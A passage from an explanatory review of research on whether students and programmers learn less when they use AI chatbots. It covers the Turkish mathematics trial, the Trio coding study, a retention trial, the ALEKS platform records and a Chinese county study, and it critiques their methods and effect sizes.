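When students' confidence in their creative writing fell below its usual level, they tended to rely on AI more than usual at the next survey. A fall of one standard deviation (SD) in confidence went with a later rise of about 0.28 SD in reliance (standardised coefficient −0.276). Reliance predicted later confidence only weakly (−0.085), and that result could plausibly be chance. Du and Yu calculate that their study had a 53% chance of detecting an effect that small, so they don't treat the result as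 evidence that AI leaves confidence intact.

*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), a study of an undergraduate course on mathematical proofs, also links low confidence to heavier chatbot use. Among students with the same midterm score, those who rated their self-efficacy one point higher sent the course chatbot 39% fewer messages. This resembles the reminder experiments, in which people who underestimated their memory used an aid they didn't need.

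In *How generative AI becomes embedded in design learning*, Li, Yang and Bao (2026) had 260 Chinese design students keep a diary for 14 teaching days. Students were slightly more confident the day after using AI more than usual, and they used AI slightly more the day after feeling more confident. Both coefficients were tiny, at 0.043 and 0.059. The second has the opposite sign to Du and Yu's result, perhaps because the design students were using AI to try out ideas rather than turning to it out of self-doubt, as a writer might. The measures also differ, since Du and Yu measured reliance on AI over months and the diary study measured how much students used it each day.

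A student who feels able to write an essay may be assuming that a chatbot will help, so higher self-efficacy isn't always a good sign. *AI Dependency, Academic Self-Efficacy, and Depressive Symptoms Among Medical Students*, a survey in Saudi Arabia, notes that dependence on AI can go with high self-efficacy even when students are no more competent by themselves. In the trials that Lai and colleagues pooled, chatbot aids raised confidence by 0.91 SD and knowledge by 0.53 SD. That might suggest overconfidence, but the two averages come from different sets of trials. A single trial could show whether students are overconfident by asking them to predict their marks on a test without AI and then giving them that test.

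## What controlled experiments find about learning with AI

Liu and colleagues' participants spent a few minutes on fractions or short texts and had little reason to remember them. Other researchers have run trials with pupils working for a grade, programmers learning a new tool and undergraduates preparing a talk. In three of the best-known trials, people who had practised or studied with an ordinary chatbot did worse on a later test than people who had worked without one, and in a fourth they did no better. A few other trials have found gains.

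### Mathematics practice with two kinds of chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest of these trials, which took place at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11 attended four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher went over a topic the class had already studied, such as combinatorics. The pupils then worked through practice problems and sat an exam with books and laptops closed. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and scores on both the practice and the exam counted towards the pupils' grades.

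The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise in one of three ways. Some had only their textbooks and notes, others also had a plain chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and the rest had a guided tutor built on the same model.

Both versions had the same chat window and differed only in their hidden instructions. The plain chatbot had instructions to help with the problem and do what the pupil asked, so pupils who wanted the answer usually got it. For the guided tutor, teachers wrote out the correct solution to each problem, common mistakes and how to respond to them. GPT-4 had instructions to ask what the pupil had tried before giving any help, to start with as little information as possible, and never to give the full solution. It could tell pupils whether their own answer was right, but had to ask for an explanation if they had reached it without its help.

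One problem asked for the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. Parallel lines have the same slope, here 2/3, so the answer is y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2). A pupil who asked the plain chatbot for the answer would typically get an equation to copy. The guided tutor was instructed to ask a pupil who had made no progress what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If a pupil said the slope was 2, the tutor was supposed to point out that the given equation was not yet in the form that shows the slope.

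The average scores are below. For the two AI groups, they are the scores of the group without AI plus the estimated effects.

| Practice with | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Guided tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The trial's best-known figures are these gaps as percentages of the score without AI. Practice scores were 48% higher with the plain chatbot and 127% higher with the guided tutor, and exam scores were 17% lower after practice with the plain chatbot. That 17% is a loss of 5.4 marks out of 100, or about 0.2 standard deviations (SD). The true loss could plausibly be from 1 to 10 marks.

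The guided tutor's exam result is more precise, and makes a loss of more than about 3 marks or a gain of more than about 2 unlikely. The guided tutor more than doubled what pupils could do during practice, but made almost no difference to their exam performance half an hour later.

### Why the plain chatbot did harm

When the researchers asked the plain chatbot "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Pupils might therefore have done worse in the exam because they learned bad methods from it. Bastani and colleagues favour another explanation, that pupils copied its answers and missed the practice.

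They give two reasons. If the chatbot's bad methods had misled pupils, the harm should have been greatest on exam problems that matched the practice problems where its reasoning was most often wrong, but the results showed no clear sign of this. If pupils had been reading the solutions, they should have caught arithmetic errors more easily than faulty reasoning, but both kinds of error lowered practice scores by similar amounts. This is some of the best evidence of cognitive surrender in a real classroom, because the pupils had a grade at stake and still seem to have copied mistakes that many of them could have spotted.

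The same analysis does not rule out the first explanation. On problems that the chatbot always got right, the estimated exam loss was 3.5 marks, compared with 5.4 overall, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. A more accurate chatbot might have done less harm, but the estimates are too rough to say how much less.

The guided tutor differed from the plain one in two ways. It had the teachers' solutions, and it withheld them from pupils. The trial can't show how much each change helped. To find out, researchers would need another group whose chatbot had the solutions and gave them to anyone who asked.

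Pupils with the plain chatbot mostly asked for the answer. Those with the guided tutor sent more messages per problem and spent 13% more time with it, and over the four sessions they increasingly asked for help or offered their own answers. Because classes were randomly assigned to a version, the guided design probably caused this difference in behaviour. But pupils with the guided tutor still did no better on the exam than those with a textbook.

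Pupils in both groups misjudged how much the AI had helped them. Those with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less or done worse in the exam. Those with the guided tutor thought they had done significantly better, when they had done about the same.

### Programmers learning a new library

Experienced adults can also miss out on learning. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who wrote code in the programming language Python at least once a week. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, but none had used Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) that lets a program do other work while it waits for something to finish.

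Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. The first was to write a timer that printed a message every second while other parts of the program ran, and the second was to fetch records and handle any that were missing. Everyone got instructions and could search the web. Half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution if they asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, in which they had to find bugs, read code and explain how Trio works.

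The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works and Shen was a research fellow. The gap of 0.74 SD is unlikely to be due to chance. News reports often give it as "17%", the same figure as in the Turkish trial, but here it means 17 percentage points, about three times the loss that the Turkish pupils suffered. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15%.)

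The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the time limit may have made the difference look smaller than it was, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

The largest gap was on questions about finding bugs. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them. The median participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and more of their errors involved the ideas behind Trio. For example, Trio gives a warning if a programmer calls a function without telling the program to wait for it, and working out what went wrong teaches something the quiz tests. This explanation fits the theory of desirable difficulties, but Shen and Tamkin looked at the types of question only after the trial.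 Nobody has tested the explanation by changing how many errors people run into.

### How the programmers used the AI

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 people into six patterns:

| How they used the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
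| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The group that kept asking the AI to fix or check their code took the longest and had the lowest scores. Because the AI did the checking, they got little practice at judging code. The two people with the highest scores started out much like those who had the AI write everything, and differed mainly in the questions they asked afterwards.

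The table is a weak basis for advice because the groups are tiny and people chose how to use the AI. The 12 people in the three higher-scoring patterns averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI, but they may have been the more able or curious half of the AI group to begin with. Anthropic acknowledges that the analysis can't show that the patterns caused the scores.

Retyping the AI's code instead of pasting it didn't seem to help people learn. Nine people pasted and nine retyped, and the two groups had similar quiz scores. Retyping takes effort, but it doesn't require thinking about what the code does.

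In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Goedecke objects that all this retyping makes AI look slower than it is, and calculates that AI users who didn't retype were 25% faster. Goedecke also argues that people who learn less from each task might still learn more overall if they do more tasks. Someone who learns 75% as much per task would have to complete a third more tasks in the same time to keep up (1 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.33), which a programmer who needs a quarter less time per task could just manage. But the argument works only if the extra tasks keep teaching something new, and an hour-long study can't test it.

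The participants also had little reason to learn Trio. They earned a flat $150, and the researchers told them to finish the tasks as fast as they could, although they knew a quiz was coming. A programmer who needed the library for next month's project might have asked more questions, but deadlines at work can create the same pressure to hurry.

Unlike the Turkish pupils, the AI group seem to have noticed the problem. They rated their own learning lower than the other group did, and in written comments some said they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding.

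### What students remembered 45 days later

Both of those trials tested people within minutes, so the losses might have faded later. *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025) reports a trial that tested people after a much longer delay. In it, 120 business undergraduates at a Brazilian university had two weeks to research a topic in artificial intelligence and prepare a ten-minute talk for a small group of classmates. Half could use ChatGPT however they liked. The others could use course notes, library databases, textbooks and ordinary web searches, but no chatbots.

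About 45 days later, Barcaui invited the students to a session without saying what it was for, and gave them 20 multiple-choice questions. The 43 students who came from the ChatGPT group averaged 57.5%, and the 42 from the other group averaged 68.5%. The difference of 11 percentage points, or 0.68 SD, would rarely arise by chance.

Students with ChatGPT said they had studied for 3.2 hours, compared with 5.8 hours for the others, so some of the 11-point gap may come from spending less time on the subject. Barcaui adjusted for study time and still found a gap of 6.5 points, but that estimate is unreliable. Few students in the two groups had studied for similar lengths of time, so the adjusted comparison depends heavily on assumptions. The published averages and spreads for study time also imply a test statistic of about 11, but the paper reports 4.9. For a student deciding whether to study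 with a chatbot, the full 11 points is still the relevant figure if the chatbot makes them stop early.

Barcaui also concludes that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, but the trial can't show this because nobody tested the students right after they studied. For the forgetting curves, Barcaui assumed that both groups began at 100%. The ChatGPT group may have forgotten more or known less when they finished studying.

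Thirty-five of the 120 students never took the test. Similar numbers dropped out of each group, but possibly for different reasons. Each student also presented only one topic, while the test covered every topic, so scores may partly reflect how closely students listened to one another's talks.

Barcaui's trial also had no check on whether the students assigned to work without ChatGPT followed the rules. Shen and Tamkin had to abandon their first recruitment platform after finding that between a quarter and a third of participants assigned to work without AI had used it anyway. Such cheating would probably make the two groups more alike, so Barcaui's trial could understate the harm.

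### Better essays without more knowledge

A chatbot can also improve someone's work without any measurable effect on what they know. In a laboratory experiment with 117 university students, Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, compared four kinds of support for writing an essay. Students could turn to ChatGPT, a human expert, a set of writing tools or nothing extra. (Yizhou Fan, who led this study, is not the Fan who reviewed the evidence on skill formation.)

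The ChatGPT group improved their essays most, but the researchers found no reliable difference between the groups in how much they learned about the subject, how well they applied that knowledge elsewhere or how motivated they were.

The software also recorded what students did, such as going back to the reading or checking their progress. Those with ChatGPT did less of this monitoring. Fan and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may encourage "metacognitive laziness", meaning that students leave the AI to plan the work, keep track of it and judge whether it is good enough. Metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, prompts a student to notice that a paragraph doesn't answer the question.

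Metacognitive laziness is similar to cognitive surrender, which is the failure to examine a particular answer. But a metacognitively lazy student may read each suggestion carefully and still never ask whether the essay as a whole makes sense.

"Laziness" is a strong word for these results. Students who monitored less did not learn measurably less, so monitoring less may have done no harm in this task. But with about 30 students in each group, the experiment could also have missed a real loss. It had a good chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was roughly 0.7 standard deviations or more, and the harm in the Turkish trial was less than a third of that.

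### Brain activity and critical thinking

Two other studies offer weaker evidence about learning than these trials but attracted far more press coverage. In the first, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 54 people who wrote short essays over several sessions. According to the news article *Your brain and ChatGPT*, one group could use only GPT-4o, another could search the web and the third had no help.

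Activity in different parts of the brain was most closely linked among people writing unaided and least among those using ChatGPT. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in the ChatGPT group failed to quote a sentence from their own essay correctly, compared with 2 of the 18 in each of the other groups. This strongly suggests that the ChatGPT group had thought little about the text, but it doesn't measure learning, since nobody had asked them to learn anything. The difference in brain activity doesn't measure learning either, because people who leave some of the writing to a machine will show less of the activity that goes with writing.

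Kosmyna and colleagues used the phrase "cognitive debt" for the idea that reducing mental effort now causes problems later. Their evidence for it comes mainly from a fourth session, in which people who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it and showed weaker links between brain regions than people who had written unaided all along. Only 18 people came back for that session, and only 9 of them switched from ChatGPT to writing unaided. Those 9 had also had less practice than the comparison group at writing unaided in the laboratory, which could explain the difference.

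In a published comment, Milan Stankovic and colleagues criticised the study's small sample, its analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in its reporting of results. Some headlines exaggerated the findings. Kosmyna's team asked journalists not to describe them as "brain rot" or brain damage, because the team had found neither. The results are a reasonable basis for a larger experiment that properly tests what people remember or can do afterwards.

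Michael Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025) surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom, with follow-up interviews. People who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking, with a correlation of −0.68 on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. The people who used AI most also reported more cognitive offloading. Younger people relied on AI more than older people did.

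A correlation that strong is unusual for a survey about everyday habits. But like Choudhuri and colleagues' survey of students, Gerlich's survey can't show what caused what, and age could affect both AI use and critical thinking. Shen and Tamkin say that surveys of AI and thinking generally can't establish cause, and give this as a reason to run a trial. Gerlich's survey is still useful because it shows that heavy AI use and weaker critical thinking tend to occur in the same people.

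### Comparing the trials

Among the four trials that tested knowledge or skill, the two with the largest losses were also small:

| Trial | People tested | Time with AI | Delay before test | Model | Result without AI, compared with the group that never had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | 839 in the main sample, all groups | Practice in four 90-minute sessions | Minutes | GPT-4 | 5.4 points lower (0.2 SD) |
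| Bastani and colleagues, guided tutor | Same sample | Same | Minutes | GPT-4 | No detectable difference |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | Up to 35 minutes | Minutes | GPT-4o | 17 points lower (0.74 SD) |
| Barcaui | 85 of 120 | About 3 hours over two weeks | About 45 days | GPT-4 | 11 points lower (0.68 SD) |
| Fan and colleagues | 117 | One session | Same session | ChatGPT | No detectable difference |

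This pattern is common in research, and it is a reason to expect smaller effects than the headline figures suggest. A trial with 26 people in each group normally finds a statistically significant effect only if the observed gap is at least 0.56 SD. If the true effect were 0.3 SD, a trial of that size would usually find no significant effect, and any it did find would be nearly twice the true size or more. The Turkish estimate of about 0.2 SD is probably closer to the true effect in ordinary classroom use. It is almost identical to the loss in Liu and colleagues' better-controlled fraction experiment. However, the tasks were so different that the true effects may differ too.

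In the three trials that found harm, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments, the comparison group did the same work without AI, so people who used AI could score lower than that group without having become less skilled. Trattner (2026) points out in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, a paper on checking facts with AI, that researchers can establish a decline only by measuring people's ability in comparable ways at different times.

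None of these trials shows that anyone lost a skill they had already mastered. The programmers had never used Trio, so those with AI probably learned something about it, but less than they could have. The Turkish pupils had studied the topics before, but even the group without AI averaged only 32% in the exam, so they had hardly mastered them. The trials measured slower learning, which could lead to never-skilling if it continued for long enough. Testing for deskilling would require a study of people who already have the skill.

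Trattner also describes an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which people made a series of decisions in a changing situation. AI improved their decisions while they had it. Afterwards, the researchers detected neither a loss of skill nor any lasting benefit. Alongside the 17% drop, this result suggests that the harm depends on the task and on what the AI takes over.

The most popular conclusion from this research, that asking for explanations protects learning while asking for answers damages it, may well be right. But most of the direct evidence comes from people who chose for themselves how to use the AI, including Shen and Tamkin's six patterns. The Turkish trial gives firmer evidence because it assigned the two chatbots at random. Its guided tutor only avoided the loss, however, using correct solutions and advice that teachers had written for every problem. A student who tells an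 ordinary chatbot to give hints doesn't have those, and can change the instruction as soon as the problem gets hard.

### The age of the models

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024, so both are several generations behind the systems that students and programmers use now. Goedecke was puzzled that Shen and Tamkin chose GPT-4o, and wondered whether participants would have had fewer problems with a stronger model. They might have finished sooner with one, but GPT-4o could already write the full solution to both tasks, so a stronger model would not obviously have taught them more about Trio.

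The chatbot's accuracy matters more for the Turkish result. A pupil who copied from a current model would rarely copy a mistake in high-school mathematics, so the plain chatbot would raise practice scores by much more than 48%. The exam loss might shrink a little if wrong answers had caused part of it, but it might also grow, because pupils who never see the chatbot make a mistake have even less reason to work anything out themselves.

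Some evidence suggests that which AI model people use makes little difference to learning. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no reliable difference between studies that used different versions of ChatGPT, possibly because the coursework seldom needed anything the older version couldn't do. Liu and colleagues used the newer GPT-5 and still found a loss. Neither result covers AI agents, which can plan and complete a whole project from one request.

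Shen and Tamkin expect agents to be worse for learning than the chat assistant they tested. Some of their participants spent several minutes rereading the instructions and rewording their questions, and may have learned something from that. An agent that reads the instructions itself removes that step. Shen and Tamkin regard their result as a lower limit on how much thinking people might hand over to AI. But they haven't tested an agent, and a programmer who has to review an agent's work could learn from reading it.

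## What school and college records show since ChatGPT

Trials can show how a chatbot affects learning over an hour or a few weeks, while schools and software companies have years of records from students who decided for themselves whether and how to use AI. Two studies published in 2026 used such records, one from an American mathematics platform and the other from secondary schools in a Chinese county. Both found that students finished their work faster but did worse in supervised tests. Neither study assigned AI at random, so the strength of the evidence depends on what the researchers compared.

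### Difference-in-differences

Suppose that pupils who start using AI in January average 70 marks before and 66 afterwards, while pupils who never use it go from 68 to 71. Comparing the users only with their earlier selves gives a loss of 4 marks, but ignores whatever raised everyone else's marks. Comparing the two groups only at the end gives a gap of 5 marks, but ignores the users' 2-mark lead at the start. A method called difference-in-differences subtracts one group's change from the other's:

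effect = (66 − 70) − (71 − 68) = −7 marks

The method assumes that the users' marks would also have risen by 3 without AI, an assumption economists call "parallel trends". Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether the two groups' marks moved together beforehand. If the users' marks were already falling in the autumn, the method would wrongly attribute to AI a decline that started without it. Even if their marks weren't falling, something else could have changed for the users in January.

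### Word problems and graph problems

ALEKS is an online mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Sina Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 3.2 million records of students working on it. The records run from mid-2015 to the third quarter of 2025 and cover courses from Grade 5 (ages ten to eleven) to College Algebra.

They compared types of problem instead of types of student. A student can paste a word problem, such as the coat problem, into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. For a graph problem, the student has to read a plot and move things around on the screen, which is much harder to hand over to a chatbot. If students were using chatbots, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to time on graph problems after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. ALEKS added no generative AI in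 this period, so any AI help came from outside.

The researchers fitted this equation separately for each age group:

average log time = problem effect + quarter effect + β × (word problem × quarters since ChatGPT)

The problem effect allows for some problems always taking longer than others. The quarter effect allows for anything that changed for all problems at once, such as a new design for the website. That leaves β, which measures how much the time on word problems changed each quarter relative to graph problems. Because the equation uses the logarithm of time, the changes multiply from quarter to quarter, like compound interest. For College Algebra, β was −0.0284, so over 11 quarters:

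−0.0284 × 11 ≈ −0.312, and e^−0.312 ≈ 0.73

That is a fall of about 27%. A word problem that used to take 10 minutes would take about 7 minutes 19 seconds, since the time spent on graph problems stayed about the same. The falls for all four age groups were:

| Students | Change in time on word problems after 11 quarters | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| College | −26.9% | −34% to −19% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37% to −25% |
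| Middle school | −9.0% | −15% to −3% |
| Grade 5 | −1.3% | −9% to +7% |

Rismanchian and colleagues think older students changed more because they do more of their work alone and can use AI more freely.

The 27% figure is the fall at the end of a fitted straight line, not the average fall since ChatGPT. When the researchers fitted a single step down instead, the fall was 10% for college students and 14% for high-school students. The 27% figure also doesn't mean that the typical student worked 27% faster, because averaging logarithms gives very short times a lot of weight. By a calculation that isn't in the paper, students could produce the whole 27% fall by copying only about 14% of the problems, if copying an answer takes a tenth of the usual time.

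The trends before ChatGPT were not quite parallel, because college students were already getting slower at word problems relative to graph problems, by about 0.7% a quarter. Adjusting for this increases the later fall to 36%, but the adjustment assumes that the earlier drift would have continued. The researchers therefore treat the study times as supporting evidence and base their main claims on a separate set of test results.

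### Tests with and without supervision

More than 400 American colleges use a version of ALEKS to decide which mathematics course new students should take. Some students take this placement test supervised (proctored) at a campus centre, and others take it unsupervised. The researchers had 12.2 million response times from the test.

In unsupervised tests, the time students spent on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems. In proctored tests it didn't change, with a plausible range from a 3% fall to a 3% rise. If students had just become quicker at word problems, they should have been quicker in proctored tests too. This difference is the study's best evidence that students were using AI, since ALEKS doesn't record what they did in other windows or on their phones.

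To find out what students knew, the researchers looked at proctored retakes of the placement test. Students usually take the test once without supervision, practise on the platform, and then take it again. About one question in 30 is an extra one that the software assigns regardless of its estimate of what the student knows. On these questions in proctored retakes, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems over 11 quarters.

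A 25% fall in the odds is a smaller fall in the share of correct answers. If 60% of answers were correct to begin with, the odds were 60 to 40, or 1.5. Then:

1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125, and 1.125 ÷ (1 + 1.125) ≈ 53%

If 60% of answers were correct at the start, that share would fall by 7 percentage points. In unsupervised retakes, the odds of a correct answer rose by 85%, which would raise the share from 60% to about 74%. At a college that relied on unsupervised tests, students' scores on word problems could therefore improve while their knowledge got worse.

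### How strong the evidence on knowledge is

The result from proctored tests comes from only 6,698 answers to 66 questions, spread over more than five years. The odds of a correct answer could plausibly have fallen by anywhere from 2% to 44%. If 60% of answers were correct before, between 46% and 59.5% would be correct after the fall, so the effect could be anywhere from trivial to severe.

As a further check, the researchers shuffled the labels "word problem" and "graph problem" at random 1,000 times. A change at least as large as the real one appeared in 5.6% of the shuffles, just above the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance. When they swapped labels only between questions of similar difficulty, the figure was 2.7%, which is below the cut-off.

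Rismanchian and colleagues argue that the rise in unsupervised results rules out other explanations, because a change in the curriculum or in the students would have moved supervised and unsupervised results in the same direction. But chatbot use during unsupervised tests would explain the rise even if the fall in supervised results had a different cause. Students who missed school during the pandemic, for example, might have reached college with weaker reading and done worse on word problems, and those tested at home could have hidden this by using AI. Leaving out the quarters up to mid-2021 hardly changed the researchers' estimate, but a student who missed school in 2020 might not have taken a placement test until 2024.

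The study times and test answers also come from different groups of students, so the researchers can't show that those who rushed through word problems were the ones who later got them wrong. They acknowledge this.

Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has been an intern there. The findings suggest that ALEKS may credit students with knowledge they don't have, which isn't obviously good for the company. Still, researchers with no ties to the company should repeat the analysis.

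One weakness probably makes the estimates too small. AI systems can now read images and operate a web browser, so some students may have used them on graph problems as well. That would narrow the gap between the two types of problem even if no one had learned more.

### Thirty months in a Chinese county

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, asked pupils when they had started using AI, which made it possible to compare individual pupils. They combined this survey, from June 2025, with up to 30 months of school records for 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in a central Chinese county of more than a million people. Before pupils answered, teachers told them to look up when they had registered with each AI app. About 80% had used generative AI by the time of the survey, mostly Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

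For pupils who started in a given month, the researchers calculated:

effect = (change in users' average score since the month before they started) − (change in never-users' average score over the same period)

The never-users are pupils who had still not used AI by June 2025. The main results were:

| Outcome | Time since starting AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Homework scores | 6 to 10 months | +18% |
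| Time per homework assignment | 6 to 10 months | −19 minutes, from about 64 |
| Monthly closed-book exams | 6 to 10 months | −20% |
| High-school entrance exam | Two years or more | −24% |
| College entrance exam | Two years or more | −18% |

The percentages for scores are shares of the average score without AI. If that average is 60 marks on an exam, a 20% loss is 12 marks.

The loss on monthly exams built up over about six months. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that pupils needed time to learn to get a general-purpose chatbot to do their homework, and that gaps in their knowledge accumulated. The Turkish pupils in the trial by Bastani and colleagues lost 17% almost at once, but they had a chatbot set up for the exact problems they were practising.

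Losses on the entrance exams may have taken longer to appear because these exams cover several years of work, including material that many pupils had learned before they used AI. Among all AI users who sat them in June 2025, the average loss was only about 7%, and the larger figures apply to those who had started using AI at least two years earlier. The evidence is also weaker than for the monthly exams because pupils take each entrance exam only once. The researchers therefore had to use an earlier monthly exam as the "before" score and could not check for parallel trends.

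### Whether the pupils were already slipping

Users' exam scores did not start to drop before they adopted AI. In the ten months beforehand, their average score differed from never-users' by only about 0.2%, and the two groups' scores followed the same trend. Pupils chose whether to use AI, and if many had turned to it because they were falling behind, their scores should have started to drop before they adopted it.

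The groups were also similar in sex, grade and family background, though the income records look unreliable. In the records, about three-quarters of the families earned less than 1,000 yuan a month (around $140), but the county's economic output per person is close to $6,000 a year.

Parallel trends can't rule out a problem that arose just as a pupil started using AI. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes gives the example of parents who leave to work in another part of China. Their child might start using AI because nobody is there to help with homework, and do worse at school because the parents have gone.

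Strömberg and colleagues reply that pupils who didn't use AI almost never had a fall this large, whatever else happened in their lives. Only five of them lost more than 20% over six months. Demombynes accepts that other events in pupils' lives can't explain the whole result, and thinks they probably played a very minor part.

The adoption dates depend on pupils' memories and honesty. If pupils had given dates that were too late, scores would seem to fall before adoption, which the data don't show. Some users may also have claimed never to have used AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* describes an earlier study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied it. Counting such users as never-users would probably make the harm look smaller than it was.

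The loss also doesn't seem to come from teachers changing their exams as more pupils used AI. It was about 23% on county-wide exams, where pupils at different schools answered the same questions, and pupils who never used AI did not do reliably worse as more of their classmates took it up.

### Whether a loss this large is plausible

The fall in monthly exam scores was 1.4 standard deviations (SD). If scores follow a bell curve, that would take a pupil from the middle of the year group to about the 8th percentile. Demombynes calls the effect "extraordinarily large" and compares it with a leading trial of AI tutoring in Nigeria, which raised learning by 0.31 SD. Riley (2026), in *The 50 Percent Problem*, compares it with American pupils' estimated losses after the pandemic, which were about 0.25 SD in mathematics and 0.13 SD in reading.

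Part of the difference arises because the researchers averaged each pupil's scores across seven to nine subjects. These averages vary less than scores in one subject, so the same loss equals more SDs. In mathematics alone, the loss was 22%, or 0.84 SD.

That is still about four times the loss in the Turkish trial, which was roughly 0.2 SD. Strömberg and colleagues describe their results as similar in size to earlier ones, and the percentage losses are similar, at 22% and 17%. But a percentage loss depends heavily on how hard the exam was, and the Turkish exam was so hard that a 17% loss was only about 5 marks out of 100.

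The loss is also large given how little study time pupils gave up. The researchers estimate that users saved 2.2 to 2.8 hours of homework a week, out of 42 to 44 hours of total study, most of it in class. A 5% or 6% cut in study time came with a 20% fall in exam scores. The researchers suggest that homework teaches more per hour than lessons do, that pupils probably used AI for other schoolwork too, and that pupils who haven't practised may follow less of the next lesson. These explanations are reasonable, but the study doesn't test them.

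The differences between subjects are even harder to explain:

| Subject | Average loss on monthly exams |
|---|---|
| Social sciences, such as politics and geography | 27% |
| Mathematics and sciences | 22% |
| English | 17% |
| Chinese | 9% |

Pupils reported using AI most for mathematics (66%) and English (55%), and only 30% to 40% used it for each other subject. Since about 80% of pupils used AI at all, at most about half of the users can have used it for politics or geography. If only those pupils lost marks in the subject, their marks would have had to fall by more than half on average to produce an overall fall of 27%. Either many pupils left subjects out of their survey answers, or using AI for some subjects harmed their work in others.

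The dates are another reason to doubt these results. Pupils who said they had started using generative AI in October 2022 had lost roughly 25% by early 2023. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 and was not officially available in mainland China, and Doubao launched in August 2023. Weaker systems existed in October 2022, but it is hard to see how they could have done so much of a teenager's homework. If these pupils misremembered and started with ChatGPT in December, their losses grew about twice as fast as usual. The entrance-exam figures of 18% and 24% have a similar problem, because they come from pupils who said they had started by June 2023, when few pupils used AI and Doubao didn't yet exist.

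As evidence that other events can't explain the loss, the researchers compared pupils' exam scores with the same pupils' averages six to ten months later, in periods when AI could not have affected them. Only 4 of 212,370 comparisons showed a fall of 12% or more. Averaging across subjects and months makes scores steadier, but this is still surprisingly few, because some of these pupils must have become seriously ill or lost a parent. An independent analysis of the original records could show whether the scores are this stable.

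Riley asked three education researchers with PhDs to review the study's methods, and all three were positive. The design is good, and the losses grew with time spent using AI, as one would expect if AI did harm. Pupils who used it for up to an hour a week lost about 5%, and those who used it for five hours or more lost about 30%. The study is good evidence that unrestricted AI use can lower exam scores, but other studies need to confirm the exact size of the loss.

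### Pupils who still did their homework

Pupils who didn't use AI almost always spent at least 50 minutes on a homework assignment. More than half of those who used AI spent less, and these faster pupils scored high on homework and very low on exams. Strömberg and colleagues count anyone who spent under 50 minutes as outsourcing homework to AI, and anyone under 45 minutes as outsourcing it fully. Among pupils who had used AI for more than five months, 81% met the first definition and 50% met the second.

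These pupils account for most of the learning loss. Users who spent 50 to 65 minutes on homework scored about the same on exams as non-users who spent the same time, and somewhat higher on the homework itself. They had not been stronger pupils before they used AI. But they may have had stricter parents or known more about how to learn with a chatbot, so making everyone spend longer on homework might not help.

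According to Riley, the Google researcher Blake Richards argued on social media that AI isn't really the problem, because users who study for as long as non-users do as well or better. Riley objects that comparing only students who study for the same amount of time leaves out the main finding, which is that AI led most users to study less.

Richards's comparison does suggest, more narrowly, that AI did not harm pupils in this county who kept doing the work. There is little sign that it helped them either. Users' apparent advantage is limited to those who spent at least 75 minutes on homework, and Strömberg told Riley that only 20 users ever did this, each in a single month.

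Riley's essay also overstates how common full outsourcing was. The 50% figure it gives for all students covers only those who had used AI for more than five months. A later version, *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* (2026), corrects this.

The harm may be shrinking. The loss five months after pupils started using AI fell from around 25% in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025. The researchers think pupils or teachers may have adapted. Riley replies that more pupils now use AI and that companies are marketing AI agents to students.

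### Comparing the American and Chinese results

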